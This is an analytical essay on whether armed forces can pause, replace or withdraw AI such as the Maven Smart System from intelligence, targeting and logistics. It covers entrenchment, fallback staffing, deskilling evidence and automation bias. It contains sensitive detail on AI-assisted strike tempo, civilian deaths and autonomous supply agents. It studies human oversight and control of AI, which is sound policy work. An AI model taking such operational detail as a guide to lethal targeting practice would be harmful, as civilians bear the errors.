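# Whether militaries can pause or withdraw AI from their command systems in a crisis

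## What a military hands to AI, and what taking it back involves

Command and control is the military term for directing armed forces: finding out what is happening, deciding what to do, and getting the decision to the people who will carry it out. Officers once did this with maps, runners and telephones. Since the 1970s they have also had decision support systems, programs that sort information or recommend actions but leave the formal decision to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces these programs from early decision trees to today's versions, which developers train on large amounts of data.

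Such programs are part of an AI-supported command system, which is the software, data links and staff through which commanders see a situation, decide and give orders, with AI doing part of the work. The United States and NATO each run one. Russia is reportedly introducing Svod, a battlefield system that pools data from drones, sensors and field reports, according to *The Autonomous Conductor?*, an essay from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares.

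A state whose headquarters rely on such a system may want to remove the AI, temporarily or permanently. The model may start making mistakes, or an enemy may have tampered with the data. The supplier may quit, or the government may remove the supplier. Political leaders may also want to slow a war down and look for an off-ramp, a step prepared in advance that lets a state slow down or leave a course of action during a crisis. How hard it is to pause or remove the AI depends a good deal on which jobs it does.

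### The jobs of a command system

Suppose an enemy missile launcher is parked among trucks beside a road. In the collection stage, a drone films it, a listening post picks up its radio signal, and a friendly unit nearby reports its own position and fuel. Somebody then has to work out that the vehicle in the video and the source of the signal are the same object, and put it on a map with everything else so the commander can see the situation. The next steps are to set out the options (leave it, watch it, or hit it, and with what), send an order to a crew, and check whether the weapon hit and whether the target was really a launcher. The check produces new information, and the process starts again.

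Military writers often describe this as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), after the American colonel John Boyd. According to Wood and colleagues, decision-support software contributes mainly to the first two steps, by processing raw intelligence and assembling a picture of the situation. It then helps with the third by generating and ranking courses of action. So most of its work happens well before someone approves a strike, which is the moment people usually argue about.

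### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, the US military's flagship AI platform, is used in all of these jobs. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, joined soon afterwards and has been the main industrial partner ever since. This history comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the fullest public description of the platform, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Strictly, "Maven" is the wider programme, but here it means the Smart System, the software that people log into.

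Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which an official message describes as a government-owned, contractor-operated commercial platform that holds Defense Department data (quoted in Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026). The Pentagon office in charge of it was called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office until 13 November 2026, when the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* reported in March 2026 that every American combatant command (the headquarters that run operations in a region or field) uses the platform. NATO has its own version, which reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026 (Rozouvan, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating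 capability with NATO*). A Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, fed its Maven system data from 179 sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen a lot since. The data include drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals, as well as documents, troop records and information on supplies.

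The program shows the user a map. Image-recognition models scan satellite and drone feeds and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and a human analyst is supposed to confirm the label. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user then selects a target and compares the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

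Language models sit in a different place, on top of the data. Palantir supplies them through a layer that it calls its Artificial Intelligence Platform. One tool answers questions about documents that a user uploads, another provides assistants with access to the organisation's own information, and a third lets staff who cannot program build small functions of their own. A former technology chief of the programme has said that the models can also take in thousands of detections from the image-recognition side and look for patterns over time. (These tools ran on Claude, a model made by the company Anthropic, when the Pentagon ordered it out of military systems in early 2026.)

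Because the system is layered, a military could withdraw some parts and keep others. Wood and colleagues make a similar point about criticism of "military AI" in general, which they argue rarely makes sense because an objection to one kind of system may not apply to another. A headquarters could remove the language tools and keep the yellow boxes. It could remove the boxes as well and still have a shared map showing friendly units, since much of what Maven does is ordinary data integration. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025) describes such a structure, with a "single pane of glass" for the user and a data management platform behind it.

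It is harder to say how much each layer contributes. CSIS cites an anonymous official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* who credited image recognition with making targeting ten times faster, and language models with making it another five times faster. If that is right and the gains multiply, losing the language models alone would cut a headquarters' targeting to a fifth of its former speed. But this is one person's estimate, given without a method, and that person's agency was helping to run the programme.

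### Advice that is hard to give up

Software can influence a decision to three degrees. An image-recognition model that labels a shape as a probable launcher gives advice, because it only describes the shape and a person draws the conclusion. An algorithm that ranks the aircraft available to hit the launcher makes a recommendation. In automatic action, the software carries out a step without a person deciding first.

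Maven, as the Pentagon shows it in public, is a decision support system because a user gives the strike order. It also takes some more routine actions automatically. Palantir's documentation describes a feature that automatically sends intelligence to allied networks once the rules permit its release.

The line between recommendation and automatic action is also less firm than it looks on paper. Project Ploughshares cites reporting from Gaza that some officers spent as little as 20 seconds on a target proposed by software, and in practice checked only that the person was male. Such time pressure worsens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubt. The essay compares a commander to an orchestra conductor who may stay on the podium while the tempo and cues come from somewhere else.

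An officer can easily ignore a single AI recommendation, for example by choosing the second aircraft on a ranked list instead of the first. Ignoring the AI is not easy when it supplies the officer's whole picture of the situation, because the officer has no other picture to use.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, told an interviewer in March 2026 that before Maven, analysts spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Maven took over most of the gathering. If it were switched off, analysts would have to go back to gathering the data themselves before they could exercise any judgement.

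The older tools for gathering information may be gone too. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said that moving from a detection to a strike used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving information between them by hand. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (Terrill, 2026) reports that since 7 July 2026 all Marine units have had to report their operations through a tool inside Maven, which replaced a manual process. The tool makes no life-or-death decisions, but removing it would be a nuisance because every unit's reports now arrive through it. This is a small case of entrenchment, in which other systems and habits adapt to a technology until changing it becomes slow and expensive.

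### Pausing, replacement and reversion

"Turning off the AI" can mean any of three things. Pausing means stopping an AI function temporarily, with the intention of restarting it. Replacement means swapping one AI model or supplier for another. Reversion means returning a task to people or simpler tools, without AI.

An imagined case shows how different they are. Three weeks into a war, a headquarters is working from a list of 300 targets that its command system helped to compile. An analyst notices that an "ammunition store" on the list is a grain depot, then finds a second error of the same kind. Nobody knows the cause. The image-recognition model may be mislabelling a type of roof, the enemy may have got into a data feed, a language model may have mixed up two documents, or somebody may have typed in an old record.

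The commander's first thought is probably to pause for six hours, accepting no new targets from the software and striking none on the existing list. In the American campaign against Iran in 2026, Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to figures Harper reports. That is about 340 a day, so a six-hour pause at the same pace would delay about 85 strikes. Whether the delay does harm or good depends on the targets. The pause also has to cover the model's other outputs. If the staff freeze the list but keep using a map that the same model labels, they will be checking suspect entries against the suspect source. Allies will keep using any copies of the list they have already received until someone contacts them. Somebody must also be able to say what would justify restarting.

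Replacement makes sense if the model is at fault. The headquarters swaps in another image-recognition model and runs the list again. If the data feed is at fault, the new model will process the same corrupted data and may well list the same grain depots again. Replacement is also slow. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has conceded that the department could not simply turn on a few other models on classified networks. A headquarters with six hours can replace a model only if a second one is already installed and approved.

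In reversion, analysts go back to the raw images and reports and rebuild the list themselves. This avoids relying on a bad model of either sort, and it gives the staff a chance of noticing a corrupted feed if they have another source to compare it with. Reversion requires a fallback, meaning the people, tools and procedures that carry on a task when the AI is off. CSIS quotes an assessment of American exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people, working with Maven, matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that the US military used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Performing well is easier in an exercise than in a war, so the ratio may overstate the software's benefit. If the ratio is accurate, though, 20 people who went back to the methods of 2003 would deliver about one percent of what they produce with Maven.

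One percent of 300 targets is three, which would be hopelessly few for a headquarters that needs all 300, but the commander may not need them all. Twenty analysts working by hand might do the essential part of the job if they worked only on launchers that threaten friendly troops that day and left the rest of the list for later. Reverting to manual work can reduce the task as well as change who does it, and how much of the task a force can afford to drop depends mostly on the enemy.

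The headquarters would probably combine these acts: pause the list, revert for the urgent targets, find the fault, replace the model if it caused the fault, and restart. Reversibility is the degree to which the headquarters can do this in the time available and with tolerable consequences. A government that wanted fewer strikes while it negotiated might also use the same pause as an off-ramp, and it would help a great deal if the staff had already rehearsed it.

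### Authority, means and the ability to carry on

Whether a military headquarters could stop using an AI system depends on who may give the order, whether anyone can carry it out, and what happens to the system's work afterwards. Discussions of human control tend not to separate these questions.

A commander has the legal authority to refuse to strike a target and needs no permission to distrust a map, but authority over the platform lies higher up. An authorising official accepts the security risk and lets a system run on the network. A Pentagon memo of March 2026 moved this role for Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the department's research and engineering branch (DefenseScoop, 2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that in November the Pentagon would not confirm who was directing the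 Maven programme, and that an anonymous source said the director appointed that summer had gone. These reports suggest that an officer who called at night to request a halt might need a while to find the right person, though they don't prove that nobody could order one.

A general can have the authority to stop an AI model but depend on a technician, who may lack that authority, to do it. There is nearly always a crude way to cut off the AI, such as closing a laptop or cutting a data link. But the commander in the imagined case wants to stop one model and keep the map. That requires administrative access, and on a contractor-operated platform the person who has it may well work for the contractor.

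Neither a legal order nor a switch gives a military the ability to carry on afterwards, which depends on having a fallback. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) draws a similar line when discussing AI's risks to civilisation. It treats the capacity to interrupt a system separately from the capacity to preserve and recover what matters once things have gone wrong, and adds that the same institutions may support both. This is also true of a headquarters, where the analysts who could spot the grain depot are largely the people who would have to rebuild the list.

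Armed forces can write the first two into rules. A disengagement requirement, for example, means that people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A force could meet that requirement in full and still have only 20 analysts when it would need 2,000 to do the work without the system. Its commanders would be able to switch the system off but would have strong reasons not to, especially in a crisis, when the pressure to keep going is greatest.

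A state that has the authority and the means to stop its military AI may still be unable to carry on without it. That depends on how much of the work only the software now does, whether enough people still know how to do that work, how quickly the state can change suppliers, and what its enemy might do in the meantime.

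## How intelligence, logistics and targeting come to depend on AI

Armed forces come to depend on an AI tool in two steps. First, the tool does a job faster than people did. Then other people plan their own work around the faster result, so returning to the old speed disrupts them too. The second step is the main reason the tool becomes hard to pause or withdraw, and it has gone further in intelligence and targeting than in logistics.

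### Intelligence

The Maven Smart System's oldest function is marking possible targets in satellite images and drone video. Wood and colleagues note that human analysts traditionally did this work, later with some automated help in sorting. In Croxton's report, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now see them, with detections marked, in minutes. He gave no error rate, so the comparison covers only speed.

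Stanley added that the change requires the military to rethink how it makes decisions, which begins the second step. A staff that gets a new picture every few minutes might meet hourly to redirect its drones. If each picture goes back to taking four hours, three of every four meetings will have no new picture to work from.

Alerts create a less visible dependence. MetaConstellation, another Palantir product, combines data from satellites, radars, ship-tracking signals and social media. Palantir advertises that users can set rules and get a notification when the data match them. Suppose an analyst sets an alert for when more than ten vehicles gather at a bridge, and then stops watching the bridge. If somebody switches off the AI, the alerts stop, and the analyst could wrongly assume that no vehicles have gathered. To revert safely, the staff would need a list of every such alert and a person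 to watch each place.

Some intelligence tasks never had a manual version. Clearview AI has offered Ukraine a facial recognition service that compares a photograph of a face with a database of 10 billion images, 2 billion of which the company claims to have collected from Russian social media. Wood and colleagues consider the service's reliability unclear, but no team of analysts could make that comparison by hand. The fallback share (f), the fraction of the AI-supported output that the fallback can deliver, is therefore practically 0. Without the software, investigators would have to identify people in other ways, such as from their papers, or leave them unidentified.

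Much less is public about Svod, Russia's counterpart to Maven, but a headquarters that built its routines around Svod's pooled picture of the battlefield would probably find it similarly hard to give up.

### Targeting

In targeting, the detections become an input, together with other intelligence and information on the available weapons. Senior US officials said that in the Iran war Maven identified the top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons for attacking them, as Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports. A person then reviews the result and decides, without the eight or nine separate systems that this work once took. On 11 March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, wrote that AI tools can turn processes that took hours, and sometimes days, into seconds. (CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the statement.)

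US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. They had struck over 5,500 by mid-March, according to the trade outlet Defence Industry Europe, and 13,000 after 38 days. After the first day, the pace fell to an average of about 320 targets a day.

These figures count strikes, and Maven was only one of the things that made the strikes possible. The first day is also a poor guide to how fast the software finds new targets, because a planned war opens with targets that staff have had time to prepare. The figures still allow a rough estimate of the fallback share, f. If the old methods could handle about 100 targets a day, f was 0.1 on the first day and about 0.3 on an average later day. Both estimates assume that the people who worked the old way are still there, but most of them are not.

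The campaign's pace now depends on this output. At 1,000 strikes a day, if a commander took an hour to notice a fault, about 40 strikes would take place before the system was stopped. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that operators have very little time to review the material on each target. He also thinks that leaders mistook the speed and number of strikes for progress towards victory.

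The bombing of a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war is the best-known error of the campaign. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Klare puts it at over 170 people, most of them students. Press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its findings, so it is still unclear what part the software played. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that copies existing procedures can lead to the same errors faster.

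By July the admiral was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. A force with few targets left has much less use for software that produces hundreds a day, and a small team working by hand could cover a larger share of what remains. Returning to manual targeting would therefore have hampered the same headquarters far more on the first day of the war than in its fifth month.

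### Logistics

U.S. Transportation Command (Transcom) moves American troops, cargo and patients around the world. Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025) reports that the command had only recently begun to use Maven. DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026) describes how it turned to AI for planning after the Iran war disrupted its network.

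*Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes how Transcom put data scientists next to the officers on the floor of its operations centre and asked them for a first working version of each tool within 24 hours. They built about 33 apps in two weeks, all inside Maven. One summarises the past day's aircraft movements and cargo flows, including how many movements were late, in about 15 seconds. This used to take a team of four or five people hours. Another scans hundreds of pages of incoming State Department cables and picks out whatever affects the command, such as a country's limits on overflights.

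Transcom could have staff produce the daily summary again within a day by assigning five people to it, provided they can get the flight and cargo data without Maven. Withdrawing all the apps at once would be harder. If each of the 33 apps had replaced a team of that size, the command would need about 150 people. That estimate is surely too high, because some apps did work nobody had done before and only some of the prototypes are still in use.

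Software that takes actions may leave problems behind when it is switched off, unlike a tool that only writes summaries. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the American forces, already has nearly 200 AI agents running autonomously, according to *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026). An agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps without a person approving each one. If an agent places orders or corrects stock records, the people who take over from it must first find out what it has already ordered and changed.

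Transcom's commander, General Randall Reed, wants to go further with "randomized push logistics", which would send supplies before units request them and along routes that an enemy cannot predict (DefenseScoop, *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*, 2026). He also warns that an enemy could manipulate the algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions". Such manipulation would be a good reason to switch the AI off, but planners would then have to find the supplies it had sent along unpredictable routes.

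For now, the use of AI in logistics is patchy. Hlad (2026) reports in *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* that the Marines were still testing a "logistics decision engine" in August 2026. An officer's paper summarised in *Epic Fury*, Air University's collection of lessons from the Iran campaign, warns that improvised coordination of supplies could make air and missile defence operations fail. The paper recommends building live supply data into the centres that direct air operations.

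### How the functions chain together

Faster intelligence produces more targets, and striking more targets uses up more munitions, which then have to be delivered. The Iran war strained this chain. Afterwards Stanley said the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions. At a September conference covered by Harper, Stanley asked whether American supply chains could sustain a rate of 13,000 targets in 38 days for months or years, and called it a challenge. The Pentagon's response is to add supply, readiness and budget data to Maven and to trace supplies back to the factories.

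The evidence does not show that only automated logistics can supply AI-assisted targeting. When the United States struck those 13,000 targets, some of its logistics tools were two-week-old prototypes. The claim is more plausible for a long war, in which stocks run down and every delivery matters, but that is a forecast.

When a commander pauses one link, the effect depends on which link it is. For example, a headquarters might strike 340 targets a day, use one bomb on each, and have 300 checked targets on its list.

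If a military pauses the AI it uses for intelligence, strikes continue for most of a day, until the target list runs out. If analysts without AI can find a tenth as many targets as they did with it, they then add 34 a day. This leaves aircraft and bombs idle, and officers may feel pressure to use them on weaker targets.

If a military receives 340 detections a day and pauses targeting for six hours, 85 will be waiting when it resumes. If the staff can then process 400 a day, they will clear 60 of the backlog daily and catch up in about 34 hours. If they can process only 350, catching up will take eight and a half days. By then many of the vehicles on the list will have driven away, and somebody has to check each one again.

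Pausing AI in logistics goes unnoticed at first because the force draws on its stocks. If it has enough bombs for S days and the fallback system can replace a share f of those used each day, the stock lasts S/(1 − f) days. For example, a ten-day stock lasts about 17 days when f is 0.4. The shortage then begins more than two weeks after the decision to pause, when the crisis may be quite different.

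A commander who pauses one link usually has to slow the others as well. Spare stocks and a reserve of checked targets give people time to take over, which a force that runs every link at full speed does not have. *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (van de Poel, 2023) argues that, for technology in general, attempts to control the environment more closely tend to produce complex, tightly coupled systems, which are more vulnerable to unforeseen events.

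### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave an influential explanation of why organisations let themselves become so dependent on a technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know the effects, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling observe in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars often cite this dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his argument.

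*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of early American experiments with military AI in Somalia, found that civilian harm increased after the AI arrived. It found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm, though the increase doesn't show that the AI caused it. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, published the analysis in November 2026. Any warning it offers came nine years after Maven began and two months after a Pentagon official announced that the project had more than 100,000 users.

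Some of this ignorance was avoidable, though. Van de Poel distinguishes harms that nobody could have foreseen from harms that people failed to foresee because they were careless. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, and worries most about whether anyone checks the results afterwards. A military that measured the effects of its early strikes would have learned more while the system was still small.

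The second half of the dilemma is entrenchment, and Maven is entrenched in several ways. Older programs are gone. Units have rebuilt their procedures around Maven, a change Stanley presents as part of its success. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make Maven a formal programme of record, and the ceiling on its contract had already risen above $1 billion. Transcom's apps also rely on what Palantir calls the Ontology, a layer that connects the data to real things such as buildings and equipment. Ryan Samuelson, Transcom's data and AI chief, told Vincent that there was not much else on the market like it. An app that looks up an aircraft through that layer won't work without it, so each new app makes leaving harder.

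Collingridge also described a "hedging circle", using the example of electricity. Planners expect demand to grow and build power stations to be safe, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the growth in demand seems to prove the planners right. Similarly, a headquarters that can produce hundreds of targets a day may start to plan campaigns that need that many, which would make a slower method look inadequate. Feldstein's complaint about leaders who confuse pace with success suggests that this danger is real, but it doesn't prove that it happened in Iran.

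### Choosing what is cheap to correct

People will make mistakes about new technology, so Collingridge recommended choices that they can correct cheaply. The test is the "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be wrong. If nobody knows that cost in advance, the option with low fixed costs is better, because a mistake will lose less money. It also helps to keep several options available, decide in small steps, and prefer technologies whose errors become apparent quickly and do little damage. Collingridge studied nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle, and found four warning signs of inflexibility: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and a need for specialised infrastructure.

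Transcom's individual apps pass this test easily. Each took about a day to build, and the command can drop one without affecting the rest. iFinder, which the German armed forces use to search their own documents, also passes, because staff can still look for the documents in other ways if it fails. The platform that Transcom's apps run on does much worse. Every American combatant command uses it, approval to run new software on the Pentagon's networks can take 18 months from the first announcement, and training AI models on classified data requires secure computing that commercial data centres can't provide.

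This exposes a weakness in the advice to proceed in small steps. In those two weeks Transcom made 33 small decisions, each easy to undo, which together tied the command more closely to a single platform. Genus and Stirling mention that small steps can add up to radical change, but they say this to defend Collingridge against critics who think that problems like climate change are too urgent for gradual methods. The urgency objection is serious for a military too, since a command whose supply routes have just closed can't spend a year on trials.

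Genus and Stirling also review critics who thought that Collingridge treated technology as separate from society and drew too simple a line between an early stage, when change is easy, and a late one, when it is hard. Collingridge replied that the story of technology obviously includes its social and institutional side. The criticism partly applies to Maven, because users keep reshaping it and somebody could have required a fallback at many points. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how such people could gain influence over powerful institutions. The people being bombed are obviously affected, but they have no say in the software's design. Collingridge also named competition, including between states, as an obstacle to changing course, and it affects armed forces more than most organisations.

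Van de Poel applies the same concern to AI and treats reversibility as a "meta-value", which limits how a system may change over time rather than what it does, as an ordinary value such as fairness would. Developers could store earlier versions of an AI system and return to one if a later version goes wrong, as with software updates. Van de Poel wants designers to ensure that the system can't remove these limits on change through its own learning, and to let people intervene while it is running, even at some risk of misuse.

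Van de Poel requires only that the system's own development be reversible and considers it unrealistic to require this of all its consequences. Restoring last month's image-recognition model may take minutes, but it doesn't bring back analysts who have moved to other jobs, recall a target list that allies have already copied, or undo a strike. A stored version is also of little use if the apps built since then can't work with it. Reversibility in this sense makes it easier to replace one model with another, but does almost nothing to help people take the work back.

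### What can revert in hours and what takes months

All three functions can quickly return to working without AI if the force accepts much less output. The table is a judgement based on how the work is organised, since no published exercise has timed this change in all three.

| Function | Possible within hours or a few days | Likely to take months | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Watching a few important places in raw images | Covering all the feeds again | Too few analysts, and older tools that no longer exist |
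| Targeting | Choosing and checking a few dozen targets by hand | Handling hundreds a day | The staff needed, and reliance on AI-processed intelligence |
| Logistics | Daily movement reports and summaries | Taking over from many autonomous agents | Finding out what the software has already done |

AI is currently easier to pause or withdraw in logistics than in intelligence or targeting. The AI tools used in logistics are recent, many only write summaries, and stocks of supplies give people days or weeks to take over. Pausing or withdrawing AI will become harder if agents do more of the ordering and software begins to randomise routes.

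In targeting, a person still makes the formal decision, so a commander can immediately reject the software's list and have officers match weapons to a few urgent targets. But this only partly removes AI from the process if those officers still find their targets on a map that an image-recognition model has labelled.

Intelligence takes the longest because logistics and targeting draw on it and because there is now more data than the staff can process. Even if one analyst could watch each of Central Command's 179 data sources without a break, three shifts would require 537 people, all able to read images, signals or reports without the software's labels.

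## How staff, skills and independent judgement are lost

A force could call on those 537 people only if it already employed them and they were able to read raw data and used to deciding for themselves what it shows. A military can lose these staff, skills and habits while its off switch still works. Commanders cut posts that the software has made unnecessary, and the people who stay get out of practice at the manual work. They also get used to seeing the machine's answer before forming their own, so they are less likely to notice when the machine is wrong and should be switched off.

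### Fewer posts

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for the Georgetown centre CSET, reports that 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000 people without it. Probasco notes that many consider the 2003 cell the most efficient in American military history. The corps, which deploys at short notice, refined the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Its staff practised finding possible targets, identifying them, ruling out the unlawful ones, ranking the rest and assigning them to firing units. They began with simple simulations and worked up to live fire at practice targets.

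The comparison includes no measure of performance, so a reader can't tell whether the two cells matched in speed, accuracy or number of targets. The two headcounts may also cover different things. Probasco counts 20 people in the corps's cell but writes that the 2003 cell "benefitted from" its 2,000, which suggests that the larger number includes supporting staff. The smaller one excludes the engineers at 21 or more companies (perhaps as many as 70) who helped develop the software, which went through a new round of changes and tests every 90 days.

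The comparison does not show that software abolished 1,980 posts, because two decades separate the cells and the Army would probably have sent most of a wartime staff home anyway. But if planners treat 20 as the proper size for a targeting cell, they will never create the other posts, and there will be nobody to call back if the military withdraws the software.

In an invented example, 20 people using AI handle 1,000 items a day, such as possible targets or intelligence reports. If somebody then switches the AI off, each person handles 5. Output falls to 100 a day, so the fallback share f is 0.1. The backlog grows by 900 items a day and reaches 2,700 after three days. To keep pace, the headquarters would need 200 people, ten times its staff. Even this example is optimistic, since the ratio of 20 to 2,000 implies an f of 0.01.

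The staff could ignore most of the items, but first they have to work out which ones. If a trained person can sort an item in one minute, sorting all 1,000 takes about 17 hours, or two people's shifts. The other 18 people can then properly examine the 90 most urgent items. This might get a headquarters through a crisis if a minute is enough and the two sorters are good at it.

A force could keep reservists to read radar images when AI is withdrawn, but they would need to be skilled at it. A group of 180 people who had never read an unlabelled radar image would not manage 5 a day each.

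### Skills that nobody practises

The best-known measurement of what happens to a skill when AI takes over part of the work comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen, much as Maven draws yellow boxes on a satellite image.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others, and the researchers compared the examinations done without it with those from the three months before it was introduced. The share in which the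 doctors found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648).

With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations. That is better than they did without it in the same months, but no better than they had done before it came. (The 25.3 percent is lower than the original 28.4, but after statistical adjustment that difference could be due to chance.)

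The AI may not have caused the whole drop. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after unusually good results. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

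A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped using it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while they had the AI. After they stopped using it, their rate was about the same as before they had it, once the researchers allowed for differences between the patients.

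Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI, since it had not improved their results. A fading effect sounds more like a lapse of attention than a loss of knowledge. Doctors with 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on AI become less focused without it. If attention is the explanation, analysts would recover fairly soon after a headquarters switched off its AI, but they would be at their worst in the first hours or days, when a crisis may leave no time for recovery.

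How far this applies to a headquarters depends on the job. Looking for launchers in drone video is a lot like looking for polyps, so a similar loss is plausible there. It could well be larger, because the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, while an analyst who works in Maven may never look at an unlabelled image. The doctors had also learned the manual skill decades before the AI arrived, unlike a recruit who starts on Maven. Starting with AI need not be harmful, though. In a study of six doctors by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, those who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies.

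Other headquarters jobs are less like a colonoscopy, because an analyst without Maven may have lost the older tools as well, while a doctor without AI still has the same camera and screen. None of these studies measured the effect of losing the older tools, so the figure of a fifth can't be carried over to military planning. Planners can still learn from the Polish study that a loss of skill is hard to see. A commander notices a growing backlog within a day, but nobody notices the launchers that an analyst fails to spot. The Polish researchers could detect the drop only because they had records from before the AI arrived.

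### Seeing the machine's answer first

An analyst who sees the software's label before studying an image has less reason to look hard, and can't compare the label with a judgement made without it. Budzyń and colleagues mention an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the image less when AI was marking the polyps.

People can also trust a machine too little. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. This may lead a commander to pause a working system for no good reason, just as automation bias may lead a commander to keep a faulty one running.

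In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) looked for both errors in future officers. In May 2025, they ran a survey experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing. The results below come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the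 advice themselves.

| What people did | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice (share of all these rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, counting only rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Received correct AI advice and did not switch (share of all these rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets showed clearly less automation bias than the public. They also changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5 percent of rounds, across AI and human advisers together) than when it wasn't (4.6 percent), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Part of the gap between the groups may reflect ability. The public got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, about what guessing would achieve, against 77 percent for the cadets, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But the gap remained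 after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI.

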